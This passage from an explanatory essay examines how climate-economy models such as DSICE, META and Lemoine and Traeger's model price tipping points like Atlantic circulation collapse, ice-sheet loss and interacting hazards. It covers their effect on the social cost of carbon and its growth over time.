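Diaz and Keller cite a 2013 expert survey in which the average estimate for West Antarctic melt in 2100 was about 3 millimetres of sea-level rise a year, with a 5% chance of more than 11.8. At 11.8 millimetres a year, the ice sheet would last about 280 years. For it to disappear in 100 years, the fastest case in DSICE, the rate would have to be 33 millimetres a year.

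In their main experiment, Diaz and Keller solved the model 5,000 times with different values for the melt rate, the trigger temperature and the climate's sensitivity to CO2. In some runs with a very sensitive climate and a low trigger temperature, even the optimal policy had no chance of keeping the ice sheet from tipping by 2100.

Their approach counts only sea-level rise, leaving out changes in local weather and in how much sunlight the surface reflects. Diaz and Keller also warn that an ice sheet could pass the point of no return before rapid melting begins. With a 50-year delay, the cost at the trigger would be 63% lower at the same discount rate.

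The economic damage from a melting ice sheet is uncertain partly because it depends on how people adapt over many centuries, for example by building sea walls or moving inland. *Economic impacts of melting of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2022) gives each country a damage function that rises linearly with sea level. The slope is random, between a maximum with no adaptation and a minimum with least-cost adaptation in every country.

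Coastal damage functions may also be too low. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate impacts* (2026) describes new research that estimates higher costs than scientists previously understood from the warming and sea-level rise already locked in by past emissions. Higher costs per metre of sea-level rise would raise the SCC, but losses that no policy can avoid would not.

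### Newer estimates of duration

In their 2022 review, Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated the threshold temperature and duration of each transition. The table compares their durations with those in DSICE, in years.

| Tipping point | Cai and colleagues | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 50 (10–250) | 50 (15–300) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1,500 (300–7,500) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
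| West Antarctic ice sheet | 500 (100–2,500) | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 50 (10–250) | 100 (50–200) |

El Niño is not among the 16 systems in the review, so a modeller who follows the review would drop the event with the second-highest cost in DSICE.

With the longer central durations and the same final damage, the cost at the trigger falls from 0.17 to about 0.03 years of output for Greenland, from 0.25 to 0.06 for West Antarctica, and from 1.6 to 1.1 for the Amazon. The Atlantic figure does not change.

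However, putting the 10,000 years for Greenland straight into the DSICE rule, which adds the same damage every year, would understate the early damage. Seven metres over 10,000 years is 0.7 millimetres a year, so a tipped ice sheet in the model would melt no faster than the real one did a decade ago, when Cai and colleagues wrote. The duration is long because the last of the ice disappears slowly, but the carbon price depends mostly on the first century or two. For an ice sheet, it is safer to choose the yearly damage from estimates of melt rates and derive the duration from it.

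### The Atlantic circulation and the value of cooling

A weaker Atlantic circulation carries less heat north and so cools the Northern Hemisphere while the rest of the climate warms. Anthoff, Estrada and Tol (2016), in *Shutting Down the Thermohaline Circulation*, valued this effect using experiments with three climate models. The cooling from a slowdown was smaller than the warming expected from greenhouse gases, so countries still warmed, but by less. The effect on welfare was modest and mostly positive.

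Anthoff and colleagues reached this result both with FUND, an IAM that can represent 198 countries, and with a meta-analysis of 27 published estimates of climate damage. In the meta-analysis, they gave each country an ideal temperature, with welfare falling linearly on either side. The average ideal, weighted by the size of each country's economy, is 1.7 °C of warming. Each degree above it costs 1.7% of income, and each degree below costs 2.2%.

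A country with these average values that has warmed by 3 °C loses 2.2% of its income. If a slower circulation cools it by 1 °C, the loss shrinks to 0.5%. If a collapse cools it by 4 °C, the country ends up 1 °C colder than before global warming and loses 5.9%, so it benefits from the slowdown only if the cooling is moderate.

Recent research suggests that northern Europe could cool by more than that. Carbon Brief's *Ocean current collapse could trigger profound cooling in northern Europe* describes a study in which the cooling from a full collapse outweighs greenhouse warming there under intermediate emissions. One winter in ten could bring cold extremes close to −20 °C in London, and extremes in Oslo could reach about −48 °C.

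The effect of AMOC weakening without a collapse is harder to judge. In *Could Europe actually cool if the AMOC weakens in a warming climate?*, Alastrué de Asenjo and Schaumann (2026) find that existing research does not settle how much Europe's temperature would change by 2100 once both warming and AMOC weakening are included. In *Quantifying AMOC Uncertainty in European Climate Damage Projections*, Schaumann (2026) sets out a method for measuring how much of the uncertainty about Europe's climate losses comes from the AMOC.

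A damage function based on average temperature also misses most of what worries climate scientists about a collapse. Alsaker (2026), in *Ocean current Europe depends on is at risk of collapsing*, lists droughts in South Asia and the Sahel, higher seas along North America, and harsher European winters. Utrecht University's *What will happen to Europe if the Gulf Stream weakens significantly?* adds more drought in Europe. A model that counts only the cooling can show a gain because it leaves these losses out.

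### Less carbon in the ocean

Economists have begun to add the missing effects one at a time. The North Atlantic absorbs a large share of the CO2 that people emit, because sinking water carries carbon into the deep ocean. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025), in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake*, measured how a slowdown in this circulation affects the ocean's carbon uptake. They slowed the circulation in a climate model by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic, and switched off the warming effect of CO2 so that only the circulation could alter the uptake.

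The ocean's uptake fell by about 0.023 billion tonnes of carbon a year for each sverdrup (a million cubic metres a second) of lost circulation. The circulation in this model was 19 sverdrups before industrialisation. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo applied this relationship to projections from seven climate models, in which the circulation weakens by 20–50% by 2100 under intermediate emissions. The weakening reduces the carbon stored in the ocean by 3.9 to 12.4 billion tonnes by then, roughly as much as a year of fossil-fuel emissions.

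The extra warming raises the SCC by 0.5% to 1.63%. This is about as large as the reduction in the SCC from cooling in META, an IAM built to study tipping points, so it could turn the overall effect of a weaker circulation from a benefit into a cost. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo describe their work as an early step because changes in rainfall, sea level and storms are still missing, and none of the seven projections includes a collapse of the circulation.

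*Response of atmospheric pCO2 to a strong AMOC weakening* also found a small effect using another climate model, in which each lost sverdrup adds 0.44 parts per million of CO2 to the atmosphere under low emissions and 1.3 under high emissions. The effect is small because many larger changes on land and in the ocean mostly cancel out. If the final damage is anywhere near 15%, Cai and colleagues were therefore justified in leaving the carbon effect out of DSICE. If it is close to zero, even a small carbon effect could determine whether the collapse is a loss or a gain.

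Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) answered the complaint about generic catastrophes in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, where they presented META as a way to estimate the cost of specific tipping points. They covered eight, including thawing permafrost and Amazon dieback, according to Inside Climate News' *New Research Explores the Costs of Climate Tipping Points*. For the Atlantic, a tipping event changes regional temperatures over 35 years. Steve Keen and colleagues objected in 2022 that the damage estimates could not be reconciled with climate science. Dietz and colleagues replied that the estimates were useful even if they were probably a lower bound.

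### A defensible range for the Atlantic circulation

The damage and the hazard rate have to describe the same event. ClimateChangePost's *Atlantic current that determines Europe’s climate likely to collapse* (2026) reports research projecting that the circulation will lose about half its strength by the end of the century. This weakening is gradual, and Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo note that projections hardly differ between emission scenarios until late in the century. Its effects belong with ordinary climate damage. The tipping loss should cover only the additional damage when the weakened circulation collapses, or the model will count some of the damage twice.

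The duration is easier to choose. A central value of 50 years agrees with DSICE and the 2022 review, and is close to the 35 years in META. The review's range of 15 to 300 years is reasonable for sensitivity tests.

For the final damage, the modeller can start with the effects that have been valued:

- **Cooling.** The 2022 review estimates that a collapse would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C on average. At 3 °C of warming, the DICE-2023 damage function turns this into a gain of about 1% of output.
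- **Carbon.** If the circulation stopped completely, the ocean would take up about 0.44 billion tonnes less carbon a year. Scaling up the results of Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo, this would add roughly 0.08 °C after a century and cost about 0.15% of output.
- **Uneven cooling.** The global average hides a much larger drop in northern Europe. If countries that produce a tenth of world output each lost 10% of their income, the world would lose 1%.

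Together these come to roughly zero, and the last figure is only an illustration. The average leaves out drought, lost harvests, storms and sea-level rise, so zero is better used as the low end of a range than as a central estimate.

The high end depends on how much those omitted effects would cost, and there is no good estimate of that. A 5% loss equals the total damage from 3.8 °C of warming in DICE-2023, and a 15% loss equals the damage from 6.6 °C. A modeller who accepts the DICE damage function can therefore defend a range of 0 to 5%, and use 15% to test what happens if the collapse is as disastrous as some fear. A modeller who thinks DICE greatly understates climate damage in general would have reason to go higher.

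The simple formula converts these choices into a cost at the trigger, in years of world output, using a discount rate 2 percentage points above the growth rate.

| Final damage | 15 years | 50 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 15% | 6.5 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

The cost rises about fivefold from the longest duration to the shortest, and fifteenfold from a 1% loss to a 15% loss. Better estimates of how a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would affect rainfall and harvests would therefore narrow the range of costs more than better estimates of how fast it would collapse.

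## What a tipping hazard does to the optimal carbon price over time

Cutting emissions requires long-lived investments whose returns depend on carbon prices decades ahead. *On Current and Future Carbon Prices in a Risky World* (Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen, 2021) therefore argues that the future path of the price matters as much as its level today. A tipping hazard changes both. In the default run of DSICE, it raises the 2005 carbon price by about half, but this added part then grows only half as fast as the rest of the price.

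Lontzek and colleagues conclude from this slow growth that society should discount tipping damage at a low rate. A simpler explanation, which fits their numbers at least as well, is that their hazard rises linearly with temperature, whereas ordinary damage in DICE rises with the square of temperature.

### How DSICE finds the price

The best policy in any year depends on whether tipping has started, so the planner cannot fix a single plan in advance. DSICE therefore solves the problem backwards over 600 years. It starts with the last year, using a formula for the welfare of everyone who lives later. For each possible combination of capital, carbon, temperature and tipping damage, it finds the best levels of consumption and emission cuts and the resulting value. It then repeats this for each earlier year, weighting the next year's tipped and untipped values by the hazard rate.

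The result is a rule for what to do in any situation, which Lontzek and colleagues applied in their 10,000 simulations.

The carbon price in each state is the welfare lost from one more tonne in the atmosphere, divided by the welfare gained from one more dollar of capital. Before tipping, an extra tonne reduces welfare by adding to ordinary warming damage and by making tipping more likely.

### The default run

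The table shows optimal prices in dollars per tonne of carbon, with the price per tonne of CO2 in brackets. The 2100 prices with tipping are averages over all 10,000 paths.

| | 2005 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without tipping | 36.7 (10) | 173 (47) |
| With tipping | 55.6 (15) | 210.6 (57) |
| Added by tipping | 18.9 (5) | 37.6 (10) |

Tipping adds 51% to the price in 2005 but only 22% in 2100. The dollar amount still grows, by an average of 0.81% a year according to Lontzek and colleagues, while the price without tipping grows by 1.68%. (The rounded prices in the table imply slightly lower rates of about 0.7% and 1.6%.)

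The planner in 2005 accepts the 51% increase mainly to make an early trigger less likely. The increase delays the expected trigger only from 2214 to 2234, but these dates are averages, and some triggers come much earlier. Tipping starts by 2038 in 1% of the simulated paths, by 2086 in 10% and by 2150 in 30%. At a discount rate 2 percentage points above the growth rate of output, a trigger in 2038 costs about 23 times as much in today's terms as one in 2195.

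On each path, the price climbs until tipping occurs and then drops sharply, because only ordinary damage is left to prevent. It probably ends up slightly below the price in a world without tipping, because ordinary damage is a share of output and tipping makes output smaller. The drop depends on the assumption that nothing else can tip. If a second event were still possible, the planner would have a reason to keep the price high.

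### Three parts of the carbon price

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2018), in *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes*, split the carbon price before tipping into three parts. Their model is simpler than DSICE, with no population growth or technical progress. Tipping permanently lowers productivity, the output that the world gets from given amounts of capital and energy, and the whole loss arrives at once. The formula for the price is

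carbon price = present value of [ordinary damage + (rise in hazard × loss from tipping) + (hazard × ordinary damage after tipping)]

Each term refers to the effect of one more tonne of emissions:

- **Ordinary damage** is the usual harm from warming, counted only for as long as the world has not tipped.
- **The risk-averting part** reflects the higher chance of tipping. It depends on how steeply the hazard rises with carbon, and it is zero if emissions don't affect the hazard.
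- **The raising-the-stakes part** reflects the extra harm that today's carbon will do in a world that has already tipped.

The table gives long-run prices in dollars per tonne of CO2, with the price after tipping in the last column. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

| Tipping event | Ordinary damage | Risk-averting | Raising the stakes | Total | After tipping |
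|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 15.4 | 0 | 0 | 15.4 | – |
| 10% productivity loss, linear hazard | 3.8 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| 10% productivity loss, quadratic hazard | 4.7 | 24.2 | 12.5 | 41.5 | 13.2 |
| 20% productivity loss, linear hazard | 4.3 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 54.8 | 11.0 |
| 20% productivity loss, quadratic hazard | 5.7 | 51.9 | 13.7 | 71.2 | 11.0 |
| Climate sensitivity rises from 3 to 4 °C, quadratic hazard | 4.1 | 2.2 | 20.2 | 26.5 | 26.7 |

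The ordinary part falls from $15.4 to about $4 or $5 because most of the warming damage from a tonne now occurs after the expected tipping date, and so counts toward the raising-the-stakes part. For a 20% loss, the two parts total between $19 and $20. This exceeds $15.4, probably because a dollar of damage reduces welfare more once tipping has made the world poorer.

Almost all the rest is risk-averting. The same is probably true of the $18.9 per tC that tipping adds in DSICE, where emissions after the trigger do not affect the tipping damage.

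If tipping instead makes the climate more sensitive to CO2, the risk-averting part is only $2.2 per tCO2, and the price hardly changes after tipping because the planner still has a strong reason to cut emissions. Events that the economy can recover from also matter less. The total price is $16.9 per tCO2 for a sudden 20% increase in atmospheric carbon and $18.5 for the loss of 20% of the capital stock.

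The absolute prices are only illustrative, because the hazard in this model is very high. It starts at 2.5% a year and reaches 6.7% when atmospheric carbon has doubled. With a 20% loss and a linear hazard, long-run warming is 3.3 °C and the yearly chance of tipping is 4.8%, about eight times the default DSICE rate at that temperature.

A lower hazard can raise the carbon price slightly. Halving the quadratic hazard at every level of carbon raises the total price for a 20% loss from $71.2 to $73.1 per tCO2. Each tonne then adds less to the risk of tipping, but the planner also gives more weight to the future because the untipped world is likely to last longer.

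### Precautionary saving

A planner who expects to become poorer on an unknown date can also prepare by saving more. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw describe two opposing effects of the hazard on saving. The hazard acts like a higher discount rate, which encourages consumption now. But consumption will drop when tipping occurs, and extra capital would soften that drop.

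They combine these effects in a precautionary return, an extra yield that the planner attributes to capital on top of what it actually earns:

precautionary return = hazard rate × (value of an extra dollar just after tipping / its value just before − 1)

For a 20% productivity loss and a linear hazard, the precautionary return is 1.10% a year. With a hazard of 4.8%, an extra dollar is therefore worth 23% more just after tipping than just before. Given the model's preferences (φ = 2), consumption must fall by about 10% at the moment of tipping. This is much less than the eventual fall of 30% because people can live partly off the capital they have built up.

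| Productivity loss and hazard | Precautionary return, % a year | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, linear | 0.57 | 14% |
| 10%, quadratic | 0.49 | 11% |
| 20%, linear | 1.10 | 30% |
| 20%, quadratic | 0.90 | 23% |

The VoxEU article gives returns of 0.6% and 0.5% for a 20% loss, but the 2018 paper reports those values for a 10% loss.

Saving and carbon pricing partly work against each other. More capital means more production and fossil fuel use, so a planner who saved more without pricing carbon would make tipping more likely. In a version of the model without ordinary damage, a constant hazard raises the capital stock by 20% and atmospheric carbon by 6%, with no carbon tax. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2015), in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, call this a green paradox effect. They add that if private savers don't take the risk into account, the government would have to subsidise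 capital as well as tax carbon.

Whether the planner saves more or less before a disaster depends on the event. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's planner builds up 15% more capital before a disaster that destroys 20% of the capital stock. Muttoni (2023), in *How to prepare for and adapt to a climate tipping point*, uses a continuous-time version of DICE in which the disaster destroys 15% of capital for each degree of warming. Her planner saves less, because capital that may soon disappear is a poor investment. In such a case the planner also has a reason to save more, which is to soften the drop in consumption. The net effect depends on how much capital survives and how strongly the planner dislikes that drop.

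Slow damage can reverse the response too. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw find in the published version of *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* that the precautionary return becomes negative if the damage takes long enough to arrive. Consumption then jumps up at the trigger, probably because output has barely fallen, while the news that capital will be less productive makes investment less attractive. Their figure of 30% more capital therefore can't be applied to DSICE, where damage builds up over 50 years. Lontzek and colleagues say that their model captures precautionary saving indirectly, but they don't measure it separately.

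### The insurance argument for a low discount rate

Lontzek and colleagues explain the slow growth of the added price by comparing climate policy to insurance. Their argument has five steps:

1. The possibility of tipping makes future output uncertain.
2. Cutting emissions raises expected output by reducing expected damage, and it also makes output less uncertain.
3. Investing in ordinary capital only raises expected output, so the planner discounts the return at the market interest rate.
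4. A risk-averse planner will pay extra to reduce uncertainty, just as a homeowner pays an insurance premium that exceeds the expected loss.
5. The planner therefore spends more on emission cuts than the expected damage would justify at the market rate, which is equivalent to discounting tipping damage at a lower rate.

They add that the price path resembles the flat path a modeller gets by imposing a low discount rate, as the economist Nicholas Stern did in his 2006 review for the British government.

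The first step is clearly right, and the second holds for most of the period that matters. Uncertainty about whether the world has tipped is greatest when the probability that it has is one half. In the default run, that probability reaches 48% in 2200, so until then lowering it also reduces uncertainty. After that, cutting emissions could increase uncertainty by moving the probability back towards one half, but discounting gives those years little weight.

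Ordinary capital, like emission cuts, can protect the planner against the loss from tipping, because capital is especially valuable afterwards, which is also why precautionary saving exists. If the return on capital includes this benefit, emission cuts have less of an advantage over investing in capital.

The comparison with insurance is also imperfect because an insurance policy pays out after a loss, whereas cutting emissions makes tipping less likely but provides no money if it happens anyway. If the world cuts emissions and still tips, it bears both the cost of the cuts and the tipping damage, so prevention makes the worst outcome slightly worse. A risk-averse planner may still want more prevention, but the premium that people pay for insurance is a poor guide to how much more.

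Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw point to another difficulty. In most IAMs, damage is a share of output, so avoiding it saves the most dollars when the world turns out to be rich. Financial economists call this a positive "climate beta". Cutting emissions then adds to risk, which gives the planner a reason to relax climate policy. Emission cuts would provide insurance if they were worth the most when the economy does badly. The 2015 version of DSICE avoids this problem because it has no random economic growth, but the problem would arise in a world of booms and recessions.

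Even if all five steps were correct, they would explain a high price better than a slowly growing one. If the planner were willing to pay 20% more than the expected damage every year, the added price would be 20% higher throughout but would grow just as fast. Insurance would slow the growth only if its value shrank over time relative to expected damage.

Olijslagers and colleagues confirm an earlier finding by Daniel, Litterman and Wagner that the carbon price grows more slowly if uncertainty about damage gradually disappears, though the total price still rises if economic growth is high enough. In DSICE, the planner learns nothing from years without tipping, so uncertainty disappears only on the paths that tip.

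### Testing the low discount rate

Those tipped paths may be another reason for the slow growth. The added price is an average over all paths, and the price on each path drops when tipping starts, so each path that tips lowers the average.

This effect is small. About 13.5% of paths have tipped by 2100. If the added price on those paths is zero, the average of $37.6 per tC implies $43.5 on the paths that have not tipped. The added price on untipped paths then grows from $18.9 in 2005 by about 0.9% a year instead of 0.7%. The same adjustment to the published growth rate of 0.81% gives just under 1%. Even if the price on tipped paths were 10% below the price without tipping, growth on the untipped paths would be about 1%, still far below 1.68%.

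The tipping duration gives a more direct test of the discount rate, because a planner who discounted tipping losses at an unusually low rate would care little whether they took five years or 200 to build up. In the 2017 DSICE results, the slower build-up reduces what tipping adds to the SCC by 50% to 56%. The simple cost formula predicts a 58% reduction at the ordinary discount rate, so the model seems to discount tipping losses at close to that rate. Those runs assume fairly low risk aversion, so they don't show how much the result would differ for a very risk-averse planner.

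Lontzek and colleagues also ran a control case that replaced the random event with a certain loss equal to its expected damage. They report that the random event raises the carbon tax by more than the certain loss does. This supports the claim that risk itself adds to the carbon price, but a risk premium is not the same as a low discount rate.

### Why a steeper damage function behaves differently

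The way the hazard depends on temperature explains much of the slow growth in the tipping part of the carbon price. An extra 0.1 °C adds the same amount to the hazard at 3 °C as at 1.5 °C, but it does twice as much ordinary damage at 3 °C. Warming therefore gives the ordinary part of the price a source of growth that the tipping part lacks.

The price in any year depends on temperatures over the following decades. If the relevant temperature rose from 1.7 °C for a tonne emitted in 2005 to 3 °C for one emitted in 2100, this effect would add roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to the growth of the ordinary price. The two published growth rates differ by 0.87 points. The rising hazard probably explains part of the remainder, because it makes the untipped world less likely to last and so reduces the value of protecting it.

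Olijslagers and colleagues find the same pattern in a model without tipping. The carbon price grows at the same rate as the economy when damage is proportional to temperature, and faster when damage is convex.

Differences in shape also explain why the extra tax grew faster when Lontzek and colleagues made the damage function in DICE steeper. They were responding to economists such as Martin Weitzman, who added a term that rises with roughly the seventh power of temperature, so that the world loses half its output at 6 °C of warming. The table shows how much more harm or hazard a small amount of extra warming adds at 3 °C than at 1.5 °C.

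| Function | Effect at 3 °C relative to 1.5 °C |
|---|---|
| Linear hazard in DSICE | 1 |
| Quadratic damage in DICE | 2 |
| Damage with the exponent doubled to 4 | 8 |
| Damage with the exponent tripled to 6 | 32 |

Lontzek and colleagues conclude that changing the shape of a damage function fails to capture random tipping. That is true of the two functions they tested, but the DSICE event differs from those functions both in being random and in having a much flatter relationship with temperature. A non-random loss that rose linearly with temperature would also produce a slowly growing tax.

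The 32 sensitivity cases, which all use a straight-line hazard, fit this explanation. The added price grows by 0.43% to 0.96% a year in all of them, even though the final damage level varies eightfold and the duration a hundredfold. Changing the damage or the duration changes the loss from a trigger at every date, which should affect the level of the added price much more than its growth rate.

Replacing the linear hazard with a quadratic one would distinguish between the two explanations. If insurance keeps the added price's growth low, the price should still grow slowly. If the shape of the hazard is responsible, growth should move towards 1.68% a year.

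### Why Lemoine and Traeger's tax grows faster

In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger find that the risk of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax more strongly over time, so this risk does not always produce a slowly growing tax. Their model and DSICE both build on the 2007 version of DICE and have an uncertain tipping date. If randomness alone lowered the effective discount rate, the added tax should grow slowly in both models. Three differences between the models help to explain why their results differ.

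One difference is how the hazard changes with warming. As Lemoine and Traeger's planner learns which temperatures are safe, each further tenth of a degree becomes more likely to cause tipping, whereas in DSICE each tenth always adds the same amount to the yearly hazard. Wiskich (2019) makes similar tipping assumptions in a different climate–economy model and considers both planners who learn and planners who don't. If a planner with Lemoine and Traeger's prior never updated it, the chance of tipping would stay at 2.8% for every tenth of a degree instead of reaching 7.9% at 3 °C.

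The damage from tipping also grows differently in the two models. In DSICE, tipping cuts output by 10% at any CO2 concentration. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, tipping instead changes the climate, and a jump in climate sensitivity does far more damage when the CO2 concentration is high. The loss the planner is trying to avoid in their model therefore grows faster than the economy.

The timing of emissions also affects the carbon price. In a threshold model, the total chance of tipping depends only on peak warming, which in 2005 is more than a century away. A tonne emitted early may bring the crossing forward, but it affects the total risk only through the warming it still causes at the peak, and the planner discounts that effect heavily. Later tonnes are emitted closer to the peak, so their price is higher. With a hazard rate, every year above the floor adds to the risk, so an early tonne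 begins to affect the risk much sooner.

Other models also support the distinction between economic and climatic tipping. Olijslagers and colleagues use a hazard proportional to temperature for both types. When tipping destroys part of output, the carbon price is higher beforehand and drops abruptly afterwards, as in DSICE. When tipping makes temperature more sensitive to emissions, the price grows faster beforehand and jumps afterwards because each tonne then does more harm.

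Muttoni also models a climatic event, in which the loss of an ice sheet greatly reduces the planet's ability to cool itself, but her results are less clear-cut. The prospect of tipping more than doubles the peak of the SCC but makes it come about 20 years earlier, whereas the prospect of losing capital delays the peak slightly. She exaggerated the effects of tipping to make the patterns easier to see. Her model also ignores everything after 250 years, which forces the SCC down towards the end and makes the date of its peak hard to interpret.

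## Several tipping points that affect one another

In the 2015 version of DSICE, the carbon price drops as soon as tipping starts because nothing else can tip. The real climate has several parts that could tip, and when one does, it could raise or lower the probability that another will. So in the 2016 version, Cai and colleagues gave each of five tipping events its own hazard rate and let one event change the hazard rates of others.

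Their SCC for 2010 is $116 per tCO2, almost eight times the $15 they obtain without tipping. Much of this increase comes from a change in the planner's preferences, because with the standard DICE preferences the five tipping points raise the SCC only to $28.

### Five hazards and the links between them

The yearly probability of each event has the same form as in the single-event model:

p = 1 − exp(−B · max(0, T − 1)), where B = b × (1 + Σf)

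Here b is the event's own hazard factor, and Σf is the sum of the influences of the other events that have already started. If none has started, Σf is zero and B equals b.

Cai and colleagues chose each b to match the average expert's probability that the event would be triggered by 2200 if warming reached 2.5 °C in 2100 and 3 °C in 2200. The last column of the table shows each event's hazard factor times its cost at the trigger, as a share of the total. The cost comes from the simple cost formula, with a discount rate 2 percentage points above growth.

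| Tipping point | Chance by 2200 in the survey | Hazard factor b | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 22% | 0.00063 | 38% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 0.00188 | 4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 0.00104 | 3% |
| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 0.00163 | 33% |
| El Niño | 19% | 0.00053 | 21% |

Greenland is the most likely to tip but accounts for little of the expected cost because it melts so slowly.

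The influences f also come from the survey. The next table shows how much an event that has already started (rows) changes the hazard of each other event (columns).

| Already started | Atlantic | Greenland | West Antarctica | Amazon | El Niño |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | – | −24% | +13% | +55% | +12% |
| Greenland | +162% | – | +38% | +11% | 0 |
| West Antarctica | +11% | +25% | – | 0 | 0 |
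| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| El Niño | −8% | 0 | +50% | +206% | – |

At 2 °C, the Atlantic circulation has a 0.06% yearly chance of tipping. Once Greenland has tipped, the chance is 2.62 times as high, or 0.17%. If West Antarctica has tipped as well, the multiplier is 1 + 1.62 + 0.11 = 2.73, because the influences are additive.

The order of events matters because Greenland's meltwater makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely, but a collapse makes Greenland less likely to tip, probably because less heat then reaches the north. For some pairs, such as the effect of West Antarctica on the Atlantic, the experts disagreed even on the direction of the effect, and Cai and colleagues used the average. The 2016 paper prints the subscripts of f in the wrong order in its hazard formula. Anyone rebuilding the model can find the correct order in the slides by Lontzek (2019), *Tipping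 Point Dynamics in Climate-Economy Systems*.

The losses from separate events multiply:

output after damage = Y × (1 − J₁)(1 − J₂)(1 − J₃)(1 − J₄)(1 − J₅) / (1 + π₂T²)

Each J is the share of output lost so far to one event, and it applies to the output that remains after losses from the other events. The five final damage levels therefore reduce output by 38% together, although they add up to 45%.

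The calibration may count some of the influences twice. Each b already reproduces the survey's probability for its event without any influence from the other events. On the temperature path used for the calibration, adding the Greenland link alone raises the probability that the Atlantic circulation tips by 2200 from 22% to about 30%. If the experts considered Greenland's meltwater when they answered, the 22% already includes its effect.

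### When Greenland tips first

Cai and colleagues illustrate the links with a simulated future in which several events start before 2200. Without the links, each event on this path lowers the SCC. With them, the SCC moves in both directions:

1. Greenland tips, and the SCC jumps because the Atlantic circulation, the most damaging of the five events, is now much more likely to follow.
2. The Atlantic circulation tips, and the SCC falls sharply.
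3. El Niño tips, and the SCC rises slightly because the Amazon is now in more danger.
4. The Amazon tips, and the SCC halves. Only West Antarctica is left to protect, and the dying forest will release its carbon whatever the planner does.

A rough calculation helps to explain the first jump. At a constant 2 °C, the extra risk to the Atlantic adds about 0.2 years of world output to the cost of Greenland tipping, which is more than the 0.17 years lost to the melting itself.

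The sum of hazard factor times cost over all events that have not yet started follows a similar pattern. It rises by about 60% when Greenland tips and falls by about half when the Atlantic follows. But it also rises by more than half when El Niño tips, while the full model shows only a small increase, so the sum indicates the direction of the jumps better than their size.

The jump is abrupt partly because the model makes two simplifications. It assumes the planner knows at once that Greenland has tipped, whereas Liski and Salanié argue that nobody may be able to tell for decades. It also raises the Atlantic hazard by the full 162% in the first year, although the threat to the circulation comes from meltwater and the ice takes 1,500 years to melt. If the hazard rose with the flow of meltwater instead, the SCC would probably climb more gradually.

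Cai and colleagues also compared futures in which only one event starts before 2100. If only the Greenland ice sheet tips, the SCC follows its highest path and the planner eliminates emissions before 2040. If only the Atlantic circulation tips, the SCC follows its lowest path, but it stays above $110 per tCO2 and the planner cuts at least 60% of emissions. Early tipping of the West Antarctic ice sheet hardly changes policy. They conclude that even if it has already passed its tipping point, the case for protecting the rest of the climate remains almost as strong.

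### Why the links add little on average

Across all 10,000 simulated futures, the links raise the initial SCC only from $109 to $116 per tCO2. With the highest influences the experts considered plausible, the SCC reaches $121. The links matter only after a first event, and the optimal policy makes a first event unlikely for a long time.

The table compares the optimal policy with two hotter paths. The baseline path is the one the planner would choose if they ignored tipping, and the high-emission path is RCP8.5, a standard scenario.

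| Path | At least one event by 2100 | At least one by 2200 | Two or more by 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy (about 1.4 °C in 2100) | 11% | 29% | 5% |
| Baseline (2.8 °C in 2100) | 46% | 91% | 68% |
| High emissions (4.7 °C in 2100) | 87% | 100% | 100% |

On the high-emission path, all five events start by 2200 in 83% of the simulations. The links therefore matter much more for judging the cost of weak policy than for setting the initial carbon price under the best policy. They can also lead to very high prices later; the highest SCC Lontzek reports for 2200 is $1,909 per tCO2.

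The 11% figure depends on the assumption that a planner can cut emissions faster than any real government could. In the model, the share of emissions avoided jumps from about 18% to 56% in 2010 and reaches 100% by 2050. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an instant adjustment is unrealistic, and that DICE's ocean absorbs too much carbon, which makes emission cuts look more effective than they are.

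### One survey, two hazards

Lontzek and colleagues calibrated the single-event model to a 64% chance of tipping by 2200. The five separate probabilities from the same survey imply a higher figure. If the events were independent, the chance that none of them starts by then would be

0.78 × 0.48 × 0.66 × 0.52 × 0.81 = 0.10

The chance of at least one is therefore 90%.

The five hazard factors add up to 0.0057, compared with 0.0025 in the single-event model, so the yearly chance of a first event at 3 °C is 1.1% instead of 0.5%. On the 2016 baseline path, the single-event factor would give a 24% chance of tipping by 2100, about half the 46% in the table.

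Whether 90% or 64% is closer to the experts' views depends on how strongly the events are correlated. An expert who thinks the climate is fragile will probably give high probabilities for all five. In the extreme case, the less likely events would happen only if Greenland also tipped, and the chance of at least one event would be Greenland's 52%. The 2015 figure lies between this extreme and full independence. The 2016 model treats the hazard factors as known and lets the events depend on one another only through temperature, carbon and the links between events. If there is a hidden common cause, the model overstates the chance of a first event and understates the chance that several events happen together.

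The 2016 model has a higher hazard, but half of it comes from the slow ice sheets, so the average event costs only 1.4 years of output at the trigger, compared with 3.2 for the single event in the 2015 model. Multiplying hazard by cost gives an expected cost of about 0.8% of a year's output in both models for each year spent one degree above the floor. The higher hazard therefore explains little of the higher SCC in 2016, which mainly reflects the new preferences and, to a lesser extent, the possibility of further events after the first.

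A modeller should therefore also avoid combining the two calibrations. Using a hazard factor of 0.0057 with a single event that costs 10% of output over 50 years would mean assuming that every melting ice sheet does as much damage as a permanent El Niño.

### Three unknown thresholds

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, extended their threshold model to three tipping points, which

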